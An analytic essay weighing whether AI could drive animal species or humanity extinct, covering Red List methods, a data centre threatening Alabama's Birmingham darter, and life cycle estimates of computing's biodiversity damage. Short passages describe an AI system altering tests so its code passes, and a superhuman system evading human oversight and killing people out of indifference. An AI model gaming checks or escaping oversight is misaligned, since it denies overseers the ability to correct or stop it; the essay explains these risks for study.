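# Could AI cause the extinction of animal species or of humanity? The arguments and the evidence

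## What extinction means and what counts as evidence for it

Extinction is the death of the last member of a species. Some people say artificial intelligence (AI) may drive particular animal species extinct, because the data centres that run it take up land, water and electricity. Others say AI systems much more capable than today's could kill every human being. Biologists can check the claim about animals against centuries of records, but there is no such record for the claim about humanity, which is much of the reason it is hard to judge.

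### Human extinction and lesser disasters

Human extinction means that nobody is left alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, point out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. The worst episodes of mass death on record fall well short of this. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5% of the world's population. Epidemics that European colonists carried to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population, by one estimate the review cites, and the survivors' descendants are alive today. One modelling team estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States would kill over 5 billion people, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it unlikely that a nuclear war would cause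 extinction directly.

A collapse of civilization would take away the governments, power grids and supply chains that billions of people depend on, but it differs from extinction because some people would survive and might rebuild. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to steer their societies, whether or not anyone dies. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects that some people survive. For example, a worldwide dictatorship that could never end would be an existential catastrophe even if eight billion people lived under it.

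A single "risk" figure can obscure these distinctions. In September 2026, the New York Times reporters Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*, reported a one in 30 chance over a hundred years of a pandemic that would wipe out most human life, and attributed the figure to the Oxford researcher Toby Ord. But Ord's figure is for an existential catastrophe, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the same one in 30 in a sentence about full human extinction. If a pandemic killed 70% of humanity and the rest recovered, it would have wiped out most human life, but it would be neither an extinction nor an existential catastrophe. Anyone who quotes the one in 30 needs to say which of these outcomes it refers to.

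### How biologists decide that a species has gone

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the standard register of species' extinction risk. It lists a species as extinct when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died" (Northern Territory Government, *IUCN categories*). Biologists must first search the known and likely habitat across the species' whole historic range, at the right times of day and year and for long enough to suit its life cycle, and find nothing. How much searching is enough remains a judgement call. According to Current Conservation's *Understanding how experts classify species as extinct*, Extinct is the only Red List category without a quantitative framework. Since 2008 assessors have also had an intermediate label, Critically Endangered (Possibly Extinct) (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026, *Three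 decades of classifying threatened species*).

The register therefore records extinctions late, sometimes by generations. Artensterben's *2026* (2026), Doreen Fräßdorf's round-up of the July 2026 Red List update, covers the 15 animal species that IUCN newly listed as extinct. Four are mulgaras, small Australian marsupials that nobody had collected for at least 60 years. Species can also be listed as extinct by mistake. In the same update, IUCN took a Californian fly off the extinct list because someone had found it again in 2023. The yearly number of new listings also depends partly on which research projects finish, as IUCN's Catherine Numa says in El Periódico's *Un total de 44 especies animales, fúngicas y vegetales se extinguieron* (2026). A jump in listings during the AI boom would therefore not, on its own, be evidence that AI had caused any extinctions.

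Local extinction is the loss of a species from one place while it survives elsewhere. The numbat, another Australian marsupial, is locally extinct in all but about 0.04% of its original range. Yet between 2,000 and 3,000 numbats survive, up from about 300 in the late 1970s, and in July 2026 IUCN moved the species from Endangered to Near Threatened. The Birmingham darter, a fish, lives in a single Alabama county, so its loss from that county would be the extinction of the species.

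Small ranges worry biologists because one event can reach every individual. Small populations are also at risk, because a disease or a bad breeding season that a large population would survive can wipe them out. The Red List has five criteria: falling numbers, restricted range, small and declining populations, very small or very restricted populations, and a calculated probability of extinction. A species has to meet only one of them to count as threatened, and Akçakaya and colleagues report that assessors use the range criterion most.

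### What drives species loss, and how much of it there has been

In 2019 IPBES, the intergovernmental science body on biodiversity, ranked the five direct causes of change in nature with the largest effects worldwide. The United Nations' *Current global response insufficient* (2019) lists them in descending order: changes in the use of land and sea, direct exploitation of organisms, climate change, pollution, and invasive species. According to Down To Earth's *Revolutionary change needed to stop unprecedented global extinction crisis*, the main causes are agriculture, forestry and urbanisation on land and in rivers, and fishing at sea. The ranking is global, so it doesn't establish why a particular species died out. Invasive species rank last, for example, but introduced cats and foxes were among the main causes of Australia's mammal extinctions.

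That list has no separate entry for AI. A data centre that harms a species does so by clearing or draining habitat, polluting a stream or adding to emissions. Ecologists already know how to measure these effects, but it is hard to separate AI's share from that of nearby farms, roads and other buildings.

The number of documented extinctions and the number of species at risk often appear side by side, but they measure different things. IUCN had documented 873 extinctions since 1500 by July 2019, according to the World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019), and 951 by July 2026, according to ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500 las* (2026). El Periódico also gives an IUCN figure of 310 species moved to Extinct in five years, which is hard to reconcile with a total that rose by 78 in seven. A 2019 estimate put the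 number of species facing extinction at up to one million. The World Economic Forum describes that estimate as an approximation, in contrast to IUCN's species-by-species work. Of the 175,909 species IUCN has assessed, it classes 49,505 as threatened.

The figure of 951 is almost certainly too low, because nobody has assessed most of the world's species. The million refers to species that may go extinct, most of which still exist. Neither figure is a rate, but *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* gives one for vertebrates. At the natural background rate of 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century, the 29,400 vertebrate species in that study would be expected to lose about 9 of their number between 1900 and 2050, but roughly 543 had already gone extinct.

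Calling a species "threatened" is a prediction that is hard to check. As Akçakaya and colleagues point out, a listing can prompt people to rescue the species, so its survival doesn't show that the listing was wrong. In one test of the listing criteria, researchers took pairs of related species, one extinct and one living, and gave assessors only data from before the extinction. The assessors put the extinct species in high-threat categories and their living relatives in low ones, though different assessors interpreted the same evidence quite differently. Warnings about AI are hard to check for the same reason. If people act on a warning and nothing bad happens, it's hard to tell afterwards whether the warning was wrong.

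### Agents, misalignment and superintelligence

The claim about humanity relies on some terms from AI research. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running code or using the internet, to reach a goal. A chatbot is not working as an agent when it answers one question and stops, but the same model is when it uses a web browser to book a flight.

Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. For example, a company might train a system to write software that passes a set of tests, and the system might learn to alter the tests instead. The term does not imply that the system has malice or other feelings.

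Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. In their review, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins link human extinction most directly to a scenario in which people build a system with superhuman planning ability and then lose control of it, so that they can no longer correct or stop it. If its goals were not fully aligned with human ones, the system might try to get around human oversight. It might then alter the Earth's environment enough to kill people, out of indifference to their survival. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins add that many research leaders consider such outcomes highly unlikely.

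### Five kinds of evidence

The best evidence for a claim about extinction is an observed frequency, which is available only for events that have happened often enough to count. For example, *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists, among other hazards, impacts by asteroids at least 1 km across, which happen about once every 500,000 years.

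The next kind of evidence is a model of cause and effect built from measurements. Hydrologists can measure how far pumping lowers a spring, and biologists can measure how many fish die when the water falls. Together, they can calculate how many fish a given amount of pumping would kill before anyone has seen it happen. Such a model is only as reliable as its worst-measured step. Teams that model nuclear war, for example, disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and the number of people who would starve depends on that amount.

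Experiments on parts of a mechanism are weaker evidence, because they leave the other parts untested. For example, a trial can show that AI help makes beginners better at a laboratory task that a weapon-maker would need, but not that anybody would build the weapon or that it would work.

Analogy is even weaker evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our own lineage likely drove some other human species extinct, and one could argue from this that a more capable AI would do the same to us. The strength of the comparison depends on whether the same causes operate in both cases, which the analogy alone can't establish.

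Argument backed by expert judgement ranks lowest. It may be the only evidence available for unprecedented events, and the experts may well be right, but they have no track record on this kind of question that we could check. This ranking is a rule of thumb, because a careful argument can be better evidence than a model full of invented parameters.

### What 200,000 years of survival can tell us

Human extinction has never happened, so it has no observed frequency, and if it had happened, nobody would be here to record it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues address this problem by asking which extinction rates would make humanity's long survival too improbable.

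"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" assumes a constant yearly rate of extinction, μ, from all natural causes together. The probability of surviving at least t years is then e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the paper rules out rates that high or higher with near certainty. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so the paper calls higher rates unlikely. Applying the same one-in-ten threshold to the genus *Homo*, which originated 2 million years ago, lowers the bound to 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century.

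Survivorship bias may affect this estimate. Only a species that survived long enough to develop science can make it, so any species doing so might find a long record behind it, however dangerous its world. But if the extinction rate were very high, most of the few species that reached science would have done so unusually fast and would look back on a short history. Humanity's long history is therefore evidence against a very high rate. In the simplest version of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model, where the ability to do science arrives by a single chance step, the bias loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two. It becomes severe only if science must take close to 200,000 years and almost never comes sooner. They find that implausible, partly because artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and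 western Asia. The bounds also fit the fossil record, since one of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well below the near-certain limit.

These bounds hold only for dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk over human history, so humanity's survival so far is no argument that a new technology such as AI is safe. Even for old dangers, the risk researcher Seth Baum, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, cautions that modern civilization may be fragile in ways that early humans were not. For a technology ten years old, the same formula at the same one-in-ten standard excludes only annual extinction risks above about 20%, which is close to useless, and for a system that nobody has built yet, it excludes no level of risk.

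The 1-in-14,000 bound on natural extinction risk is not evidence that AI is dangerous either. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that man-made extinction risks are probably larger than natural ones, but they base this on a separate argument that they say relies far more on speculation. Their example is the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in 1962 alone was more than four times the bound. Both inputs are guesses, so this comparison belongs at the bottom of the scale of evidence, even though the bound itself is near the top.

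### Writing a claim as a chain

A useful way to test any claim that AI could cause an extinction is to list the conditions that must all hold for it to happen, then check which of them anyone has observed.

Parreys' thermal snail, one of the 15 species in the July 2026 update, lived only in Lake Pețea, a warm-spring lake in Romania. People pumped so much groundwater that the lake dried up almost completely in 2014. The wild snails were gone by September of that year, attempts to breed captive ones failed, and the last died in June 2016. People observed each of these steps, so there is little room for dispute about how the species went extinct.

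The claim about humanity might run like this:

1. Someone builds an AI system that far outperforms people.
2. The system pursues something its developers did not intend.
3. People fail to notice in time, or cannot correct or stop it.
4. Its actions kill people on a vast scale.
5. The killing reaches everyone, including those in remote places, and leaves no group able to recover.

Evidence for one condition is not necessarily evidence for the next. An experiment that demonstrates misalignment is relevant to the second condition but almost irrelevant to the fifth. Scale also matters, because an agent evading its operators for an afternoon is only weak evidence that a system could become permanently impossible to switch off.

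The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its links, each estimated assuming the earlier ones hold. Five links at 90% give 59%, and five at 50% give 3%, so modest disagreements about each step can become large ones about the outcome. A system capable enough to satisfy the first condition may also make the third much more likely, in which case estimating the links separately gives too low an answer. The total risk can also be higher than the figure for any one chain, because AI could contribute to human extinction by another route, such as an engineered pathogen, which needs its own chain.

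## A data centre in Alabama and a fish found in one county

The Birmingham darter is a two-inch fish that lives only in Valley Creek and its tributaries in Jefferson County, Alabama. Crews are clearing forest upstream of one population to build Project Marvel, a data centre campus in Bessemer. Biologists who study the fish say the project could wipe out that population and push the species closer to extinction. This claim is easier to check than most claims about AI and wildlife because it concerns a specific fish, creek and building site.

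### The fish and the building site

Museums have held Birmingham darters since the 1960s, but biologists long mistook them for another species, the Warrior darter. Biologists described them as a separate species in 2025, after genetic studies and comparisons of scales, fin rays and colouring. This history comes from the Center for Biological Diversity's *Petition to Protect the Birmingham Darter* (2025), in which the conservation group asked the US government to list the fish as threatened or endangered. The petition is advocacy, but it is also the fullest public collection of survey records.

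It counts six populations, which matches the number of streams where collectors have found the fish. But Valley Creek has two separate sites, and nobody has collected a darter in Fivemile Creek since 2006.

| Site | What collectors have found | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Fivemile Creek | About 210 museum specimens, 1966–2006 | Limestone quarrying |
| Valley Creek, Bessemer | Sightings in 2007 and 2019 (five fish in 2019) | Silt and urban pollution |
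| Valley Creek, Midfield | Present in January 2025, little else known | Urban development |
| Nabors Branch | Several sightings since 2018 | Urban runoff, industry upstream |
| Blue Creek | 26 specimens from visits between 2019 and 2025 | Little studied |
| Halls Creek | Three fish in a small tributary | Stormwater |
| Little Blue Creek | First seen in October 2025 | Project Marvel |

These records show where the fish lives, but not whether its numbers are rising or falling. Two of the biologists who described the species guess that no more than a few thousand are alive. *The darter fish and the data center* (Hedgepeth and Isom, 2025) reports that the biologists' 2025 description called for an urgent systematic survey.

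Project Marvel would have 18 buildings with 4.5 million square feet of floor space on 700 acres, according to *Trump Administration Stalling Protections for Imperiled Fish Near Massive Alabama Data Center* (Pillion, 2026). It would draw about 1,200 megawatts, almost half the capacity of one of Alabama Power's large generating plants. QTS, a data centre developer based in Virginia, bought the project for $432 million in June 2026. The site has gained another 900 acres since the original plan.

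The headwaters of Little Blue Creek are on the site. In June 2025 Thomas Near, a Yale biologist who helped describe the darter, said it was "very likely" to live in the creek, though he had no access to check. Pillion and Hedgepeth (2025) reported in *A proposed Bessemer data center faces new hurdles* that his team found it just downstream of the site in October. The original developers had said the fish was not on their land. The finding does not rule this out, because Near's team could not enter the private site and the developers had not published their environmental assessments.

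### From cleared forest to a lost population

Marketplace's *Alabama residents weigh fighting or fleeing new data center* (November 2026) described workers felling trees from 6:30 every morning, with hundreds of acres still to clear.

Rain then washes the bare soil into the creek. The measurements supporting this step come from elsewhere, including the quarry on neighbouring Fivemile Creek. In 2002, state inspectors there found 755 milligrams of suspended solids per litre of discharge. The quarry's 2020 permit allows a daily maximum of 45. In August 2004, the water was about five times as cloudy below the quarry's outflow as above it. These figures can't be used to predict how much sediment will reach Little Blue Creek, because a quarry pumps muddy water straight into a stream, while a building site loses soil mostly in storms.

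Birmingham darters live on the bottom, mostly among gravel and cobbles, and related darters need clean surfaces to stick their eggs to. In Marketplace's *Alabama data center could cause rare fish species to go extinct*, Worth Pugh of the University of Alabama says fine sediment sometimes buries the fish and sometimes their habitat. Near's observations in 2019 at the Bessemer site on Valley Creek are consistent with this. Compacted silt covered most of the bed, and he found only five darters, all on one small patch of gravel. He made a single visit to a polluted stretch of water, so silt may not be the only explanation.

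The loss of the Little Blue Creek population is a prediction. Near told Hedgepeth and Isom that the project would "nuke" the creek, first through seven years or more of muddy runoff and then through warmer water once the data centre is running. He knows these fish as well as anyone, but this is a judgement with no probability attached. The loss may not be certain, because the species has survived a century of mining, steel-making and suburban growth, and a few darters remain in Valley Creek, where at least 90% of the watershed is developed.

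Water loss could do more damage than mud. In October 2025, during a drought, Near found parts of Little Blue Creek already dry. The developers asked a local utility about getting 2 million gallons a day, nearly half of what it supplied in 2015, and nobody has said where the water would come from. (Hedgepeth and Isom give 2 billion gallons a day, from a county filing, but that is more than 400 times the utility's 2015 supply, so "billion" should almost certainly be "million".) If the water came from new wells nearby, pumping could also lower Blue Creek and Fivemile Creek, the Center for Biological Diversity warns.

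In the early 2000s the quarry cut into the aquifer that feeds Fivemile Creek, according to Nelson Brooke of the conservation group Black Warrior Riverkeeper. A mile of the creek ran dry and sinkholes opened in its bed. Bernie Kuhajda, a darter specialist, thinks the creek's darter population once numbered in the thousands and that a few hundred at most survive near the mouth. The population may be gone altogether, but the evidence is limited. The petition describes the 2006 collection, which found six fish, as the latest attempt to find any, but Hedgepeth and Isom mention more recent sampling that suggests a local extinction. Nobody has shown that the Fivemile darters have died out by the standard IUCN uses for whole species.

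The species would survive even if all the darters in Little Blue Creek died. Runoff from the site can't reach Halls Creek or Nabors Branch, because both join Valley Creek further upstream. The danger to those populations is indirect, because the species would have fewer fish, less genetic variety and one less source of colonists after a bad year elsewhere. The petition cites a study of a topminnow, a small Mexican fish, that lost genetic variation when it died out locally and then recolonised. The newcomers tolerated harsh conditions less well and carried more parasites until fish from a nearby population restored the variation. Near thinks few darters move between populations, so the same could plausibly happen here. But the species would go extinct only if every other population also died out, mostly for reasons unrelated to the data centre. The petition's evidence doesn't justify its unqualified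 claim that the fish "will go extinct" without protection.

### Thriving and in trouble at the same time

In a passage about Pugh's fieldwork, Marketplace describes the fish as thriving. It then quotes Chase Brownstein, another of the Yale biologists who described the species, saying it is in "real, real trouble". Both descriptions can be true if one is about the present and the other about the future. The Little Blue Creek population looks fairly robust today, but it lives below a construction site and occupies a small part of a range that Brownstein says takes less than two hours to drive around.

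But the species as a whole does not seem to be "thriving". One population has collapsed or disappeared, and surveyors found only five fish at the Bessemer site on Valley Creek in its last reported survey.

### The petition, the missed deadline and QTS's promises

The Center for Biological Diversity filed its petition on 13 November 2025. The US Fish and Wildlife Service then had 90 days, where practicable, to say whether the petition contained enough evidence to justify a full review, but it gave no answer. On 12 November 2026 the group and two Alabama organisations gave notice that they would sue (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Launched to Protect Rare Birmingham Darters*, 2026). They must by law wait 60 days after giving notice, so the earliest they can file is January 2027.

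Four days after that notice, the Center expanded a separate lawsuit that accuses the Service of refusing to issue overdue protections for other species. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Alleged Trump Policy Against Protecting Wildlife Under Endangered Species Act* (2026) reports three new listings in President Trump's second term, compared with an average of 34 a year since 1973. These figures come from a litigant, and long delays predate this administration. The Center petitioned to protect another Alabama fish, the coal darter, in 2010 and was still waiting for a final decision when it sued in April 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center For Biological Diversity v. Burgum*.

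A listing would probably force QTS to make accommodations for the fish, but even if the Service had met every deadline, final protection might not have arrived until late 2027, about a year after the clearing began. A new federal rule, described in Earthjustice's *Conservation Groups Plan to Sue Trump Over Attempts to Eliminate Protections*, could also weaken that protection. It abandons the long-standing view that the Endangered Species Act protects listed animals from habitat destruction. Opponents are challenging the rule in court. If it survives, a listing would do little to protect the darter from buried gravel or a dry creek.

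QTS declined an interview with Marketplace. Its website promises to avoid wetlands and minimise the impact on the community. Charles Miller of the Alabama Rivers Alliance, which opposes the project, says the developer has set no benchmarks or goals, and without them it's hard to judge whether the promises would protect the fish. In October 2026, Bessemer's new mayor asked QTS to pause work until it met city officials. The company replied that it would continue clearing, which the city had already permitted, according to Pillion.

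### What happened to the snail darter

Biologists made a similar prediction about another small fish, the snail darter, which they discovered in 1973 in the Little Tennessee River, just above the unfinished Tellico Dam. They knew of no other population and expected the reservoir to wipe the fish out. The Supreme Court halted the dam in 1978 to protect the snail darter, but Congress exempted the project the next year and the reservoir filled.

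The population in that stretch of river died out, as the biologists had predicted. Despite fears of a global extinction, the species survived, partly because biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers before the reservoir filled, and partly because the original surveys had missed other populations. Biologists began finding those populations in 1980, and the Fish and Wildlife Service took the snail darter off the endangered list in 2022.

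Surveys may have missed Birmingham darters too, since collectors found five of the seven known sites in 2018 or later. But there are fewer places left to find them, because the species depends on scattered outcrops of limestone and similar rock within one small creek system. The snail darter turned up in other rivers across a large basin.

The snail darter may not be a separate species. In January 2025 a team that included Near argued in *Current Biology* that it is an eastern population of the stargazing darter, which also lives west of the Mississippi. If so, the dam could have caused only a local extinction. Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who argued the fish's case in the Supreme Court, objected that merging species like this is a convenient way to cut back the Endangered Species Act.

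The Birmingham darter's status also depends on how biologists define a species. Under the old classification, its disappearance would have been the local extinction of some Warrior darters. The visible differences are slight (for example, it has 13 pectoral fin rays where most of its close relatives have 14), but the genetic evidence points to more than a million years of separation. Near, who helped to name the new species, was willing to argue against recognising the most famous darter as a separate species, which counts a little in the Birmingham darter's favour.

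### Whether AI would be the cause

Any large building site on that land could bury the same gravel. In 2018 the Center for Biological Diversity threatened to sue over a Mazda Toyota car factory near Huntsville, Alabama, which it said would damage the habitat of one of the last two populations of the spring pygmy sunfish, according to Common Dreams' *Lawsuit Launched to Protect Critically Endangered Alabama Fish From Auto Plant* (2018). The warning about Project Marvel is almost the same, but concerns a different fish and a data centre instead of a factory. The Project Marvel watershed also lies in the path of a planned highway, the Northern Beltline, though Miller expects that threat to arrive decades later.

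If the Little Blue Creek darters disappear, the immediate cause will probably be mud, heat or a lack of water. AI could still be an indirect cause, as a reason for building the data centre. The land was zoned for agriculture until June 2025, so without the demand for data centres the forest might well have stood for years. But when the Center wrote its petition, the developers had not settled on an end user, and data centres also store files and run websites. Until the tenant and its workload are public, nobody can say how much of the project is due to AI.

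Showing that the project caused a local extinction would take better data than anyone had in 2025. Biologists would need fish counts from before the heavy construction, measurements of mud and flow above and below the site, and a comparison stream with the same weather. Neighbouring Blue Creek might serve as the comparison if the project doesn't affect it. Without these data, people could blame the data centre for deaths caused by a drought, or blame a drought for deaths caused by the data centre. The counts Pugh is now making by wading in the creek may become the most useful evidence in the dispute. These measurements would not show how emissions from the power plants supplying the site affect species, which researchers can only estimate with models.

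### A tortoise in Nevada and a crayfish in Nashville

In June 2026 the federal Bureau of Land Management approved the 167-megawatt Townsite data centre on desert tortoise habitat in Boulder City, Nevada. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Challenges Public Lands Data Center in Nevada* (2026) says the bureau relied on its earlier authorization of a solar project at the same site instead of doing a new environmental review. The tortoise ranges across a large part of the Mojave Desert, so the data centre could remove some of its habitat but could not by itself cause its extinction. The tortoises might also have lost this land without AI, since the bureau had already approved it for solar panels.

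The Nashville crayfish's situation is closer to the darter's, because it lives almost entirely in one creek system, Mill Creek in Tennessee. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Letter Urges Reconsideration of Proposed Data Center Near Nashville Zoo* (2026), the company DC BLOX proposed a data centre of up to 50 megawatts beside the zoo, and objectors fear that its stormwater would degrade the creek's tributaries. Unlike the darter, the crayfish is already on the federal endangered list, so its defenders can invoke the Endangered Species Act.

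As of mid-November 2026, no documented extinction has been caused by AI infrastructure, and the darters of Little Blue Creek are still alive. This is only mildly reassuring, because most large AI data centres are at most a few years old and the Red List records changes too slowly to show their effects yet.

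## Estimates of species loss from AI's electricity, hardware and uses

Biologists can't directly count the species lost because a power station burned gas for a data centre, since its emissions mix with those from other sources and most of the damage comes decades later. Researchers instead estimate the loss using life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from manufacture to disposal. Two studies from Purdue University in Indiana apply this method to computing's effects on wildlife. They report their results in species-years (species·yr), which are easy to mistake for a count of extinctions.

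### From a kilowatt-hour to a species-year

The calculation starts with the electricity a computer uses. The researcher looks up how much carbon dioxide, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides the local power stations emit per kilowatt-hour, and how much water they consume. Multiplying each amount by a conversion factor gives the estimated ecological damage. Both Purdue studies take their conversion factors from ReCiPe 2016, a method that the Dutch public health institute, RIVM (2018), documents in full.

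Shi and Ding (2026), in *BIRDS*, their study of the large language models behind chatbots, write the calculation as:

BI = Σ_c M_c × Φ_c(T), where M_c = Σ_q X_q × I_q,c(r)

- BI is the biodiversity impact, in species-years.
- c is a type of environmental stress, such as warming or acid soil, and Σ_c means adding up all nine types.
- M_c is the total stress of type c, in a unit such as kilograms of carbon dioxide.
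- q is an activity, such as using electricity or shipping a chip, and Σ_q means adding up all the activities.
- X_q is the amount of the activity, such as the number of kilowatt-hours.
- I_q,c(r) is the stress of type c that one unit of activity q causes in region r.
- Φ_c(T) is the factor that converts stress of type c into species-years, counting the damage over the next T years.

Here is the sum for one kilowatt-hour from an invented power grid, using made-up amounts but the real factors. T is 100 years, the horizon Shi and Ding normally use.

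| Stress | Amount per kWh | Factor, species·yr per unit | Damage, 10⁻¹⁰ species·yr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 0.2 kg | 2.80×10⁻⁹ | 5.60 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 0.0002 kg | 2.12×10⁻⁷ | 0.42 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.0002 kg | 1.29×10⁻⁷ | 0.26 |
| Water consumed | 0.002 m³ | 1.35×10⁻⁸ | 0.27 |
| Total | | | 6.55 |

The choice of T makes a big difference. In the units of the last column, the same kilowatt-hour scores about 1.7 over 20 years and about 51 over 1,000 years. The emissions are the same in both cases, but carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for centuries, so a longer horizon counts more of its damage. For the average US grid, Shi and Ding attribute 71.1% of the damage to warming at 20 years, 89.1% at 100 years and 98.7% at 1,000 years.

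Warming accounts for much of the total, and RIVM calculates the factor for carbon dioxide by multiplying four numbers. Over a century, a kilogram of carbon dioxide adds 4.76×10⁻¹⁴ degree-years of warming (one degree-year is one extra degree Celsius for one year). Each degree eliminates 3.7% of species. The world has 1.08×10¹⁴ square metres of natural or semi-natural land, and each square metre holds an average of 1.48×10⁻⁸ species. The product is 2.8×10⁻⁹.

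The 3.7% figure is the weakest of the four. It comes from a 2015 review of extinction forecasts, which put the loss at 2.8% of species for 0.8 °C of warming and 15.7% for 4.3 °C. RIVM draws a straight line between those two points, which assumes that each degree of warming causes the same loss. If each degree caused half that loss, the score for an average US kilowatt-hour would fall by almost half.

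### Why a species-year is not an extinction

RIVM defines the species-year as local species loss added up over time. Its practical meaning depends on the average density of 1.48×10⁻⁸ species per square metre, or one species for every 68 square kilometres. In effect, RIVM divides the world's natural land equally among about 1.6 million land species. A real forest of 68 square kilometres holds thousands of species, but most of them also live elsewhere.

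One species-year is therefore the damage from removing every species from 68 square kilometres for one year. Removing 1% of the species from 6,800 square kilometres for a year, or from 68 square kilometres for a century, counts as the same amount of damage. In all three cases, every species removed might be thriving elsewhere, so the number of global extinctions could be zero.

The score can also understate a loss. If a beetle species lives only on one square kilometre and everything there dies, the species is extinct, but the score is only 0.015 species·yr for each year the land stays empty, because the method does not account for whether the beetle lives anywhere else. Similarly, a campus drawing 1,200 megawatts all year, as Project Marvel would, scores about 7 species·yr a year at Californian emission rates, whether or not the Birmingham darter survives.

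The climate part of the score uses forecasts of species going extinct, which are the source of the 3.7%, but RIVM puts them into a formula that measures local loss. This part is therefore closer to a measure of global extinction than the parts for acid soil or water are, and adding the parts together obscures that difference. Even the climate part counts damage only until the end of the time horizon, although extinction is permanent.

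Other methods, such as LC-IMPACT, try to measure global extinction. *Environmental impacts from European food consumption can be reduced with carbon pricing* applies LC-IMPACT to farmland. On its scale, a species scores 0 if people have had no effect on it and 1 if it is extinct everywhere. *Resource footprints and their ecosystem consequences* explains that, for land and water use, the method gives more weight to species with small ranges and to those in the higher Red List categories. LC-IMPACT is much more relevant to whether AI will drive animals extinct, but neither Purdue study uses it.

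### FABRIC's estimates for chips and supercomputers

The earlier of the two studies introduced the FABRIC framework. According to Purdue University's *Purdue ECE research reveals how computing impacts global biodiversity* (2025), it was the first to trace computing's effect on biodiversity from the chip factory to disposal. Ding, Shi and their colleagues modelled nine processors and graphics chips, along with memory and storage drives, and then modelled three complete systems.

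The largest of these was Perlmutter, a US government supercomputer with 7,168 graphics chips. The team estimated that making, shipping and scrapping its hardware does 2.0×10⁻⁴ species·yr of damage in total. Running it uses 27.4 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, which at average US emission rates does another 2.51×10⁻³ species·yr of damage annually, about 60 times one year's share of the hardware damage. About 400 such machines would together do one species·yr of damage annually.

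These figures leave out the mining and refining of raw materials, because the team judged the supply chains too opaque to trace. They also leave out climate change and include only acid pollution, excess nutrients and toxic chemicals. This is the main reason FABRIC's figure for a kilowatt-hour, about 9×10⁻¹¹ species·yr, is a seventh of what Shi and Ding later calculated for California.

Ding said the study shows that "low carbon doesn't always mean low biodiversity impact". She may be right, but FABRIC is a poor test of this because it gives carbon no weight. BIRDS is a better test because it includes warming. Of the four places Shi and Ding compare, Norway has the lowest carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour, but France does the least damage overall, at 2.52×10⁻¹⁰ species·yr against Norway's 3.57×10⁻¹⁰. Norway's electricity consumes more water, which outweighs its advantage in carbon and air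 pollution. This result is for a 100-year horizon. At 20 years and at 1,000 years, Norway does less damage than France.

Shi and Ding also checked whether the disagreement holds hour by hour. On the four days they first sampled, the lowest-carbon region and the least damaging region differed in 51% of hours. When they repeated the comparison with 256 combinations of dates, the median share of hours was 17.7%. So at the 100-year horizon, a company that chose the lowest-carbon grid would usually also choose the one that does the least damage to wildlife.

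### BIRDS and 100 trillion tokens a day

For BIRDS, Shi and Ding measured how much electricity language models use to answer requests. They ran openly available models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on three types of Nvidia graphics chip, and sampled the power draw every 25 milliseconds. The requests included everyday chat, hard exam questions, code completion and summaries of long documents.

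Shi and Ding then worked out the damage per token (a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word) and multiplied it by the traffic that companies report. Google's traffic rose from 313 billion tokens a day in May 2024 to 103.2 trillion in May 2026. At 100 trillion tokens a day, the total is about 0.85 species·yr a year. They compare this to 94,378 passengers each taking a return flight between New York and London, or about one large planeload a day.

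The estimate applies measurements from one set of machines to traffic handled by another. Google mostly runs its own models on chips it designed, which could use more or less electricity per token than the ones Shi and Ding tested. They describe their figures as comparative estimates rather than exact measurements, which seems right. I would trust BIRDS to show that one way of running a model does more damage than another, but not to estimate the total to within a factor of two.

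More than 95% of the damage comes from running the models, and only a few percent from making and transporting the chips. This appears to conflict with *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025), which cites research attributing most emissions to hardware manufacturing and mining now that data centres have become more efficient. The results differ partly because Shi and Ding's hardware figure covers the processor and memory chips but not circuit boards, casings or other parts. Hardware's share also depends on how clean the electricity is. If hardware causes 5% of the damage on an average grid, it would cause about a third on a grid ten times cleaner. As power stations get cleaner, a larger share of the damage will come from mines and chip factories, where the Purdue data are sparsest.

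### The same sum for every data centre

The 0.85 covers only part of what AI does. A cruder way to estimate the total is to start from the electricity that all data centres use. The International Energy Agency puts this at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, so with Shi and Ding's factors for France and California the sums are:

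- France: 485×10⁹ kWh × 2.52×10⁻¹⁰ = about 120 species·yr
- California: 485×10⁹ kWh × 6.63×10⁻¹⁰ = about 320 species·yr

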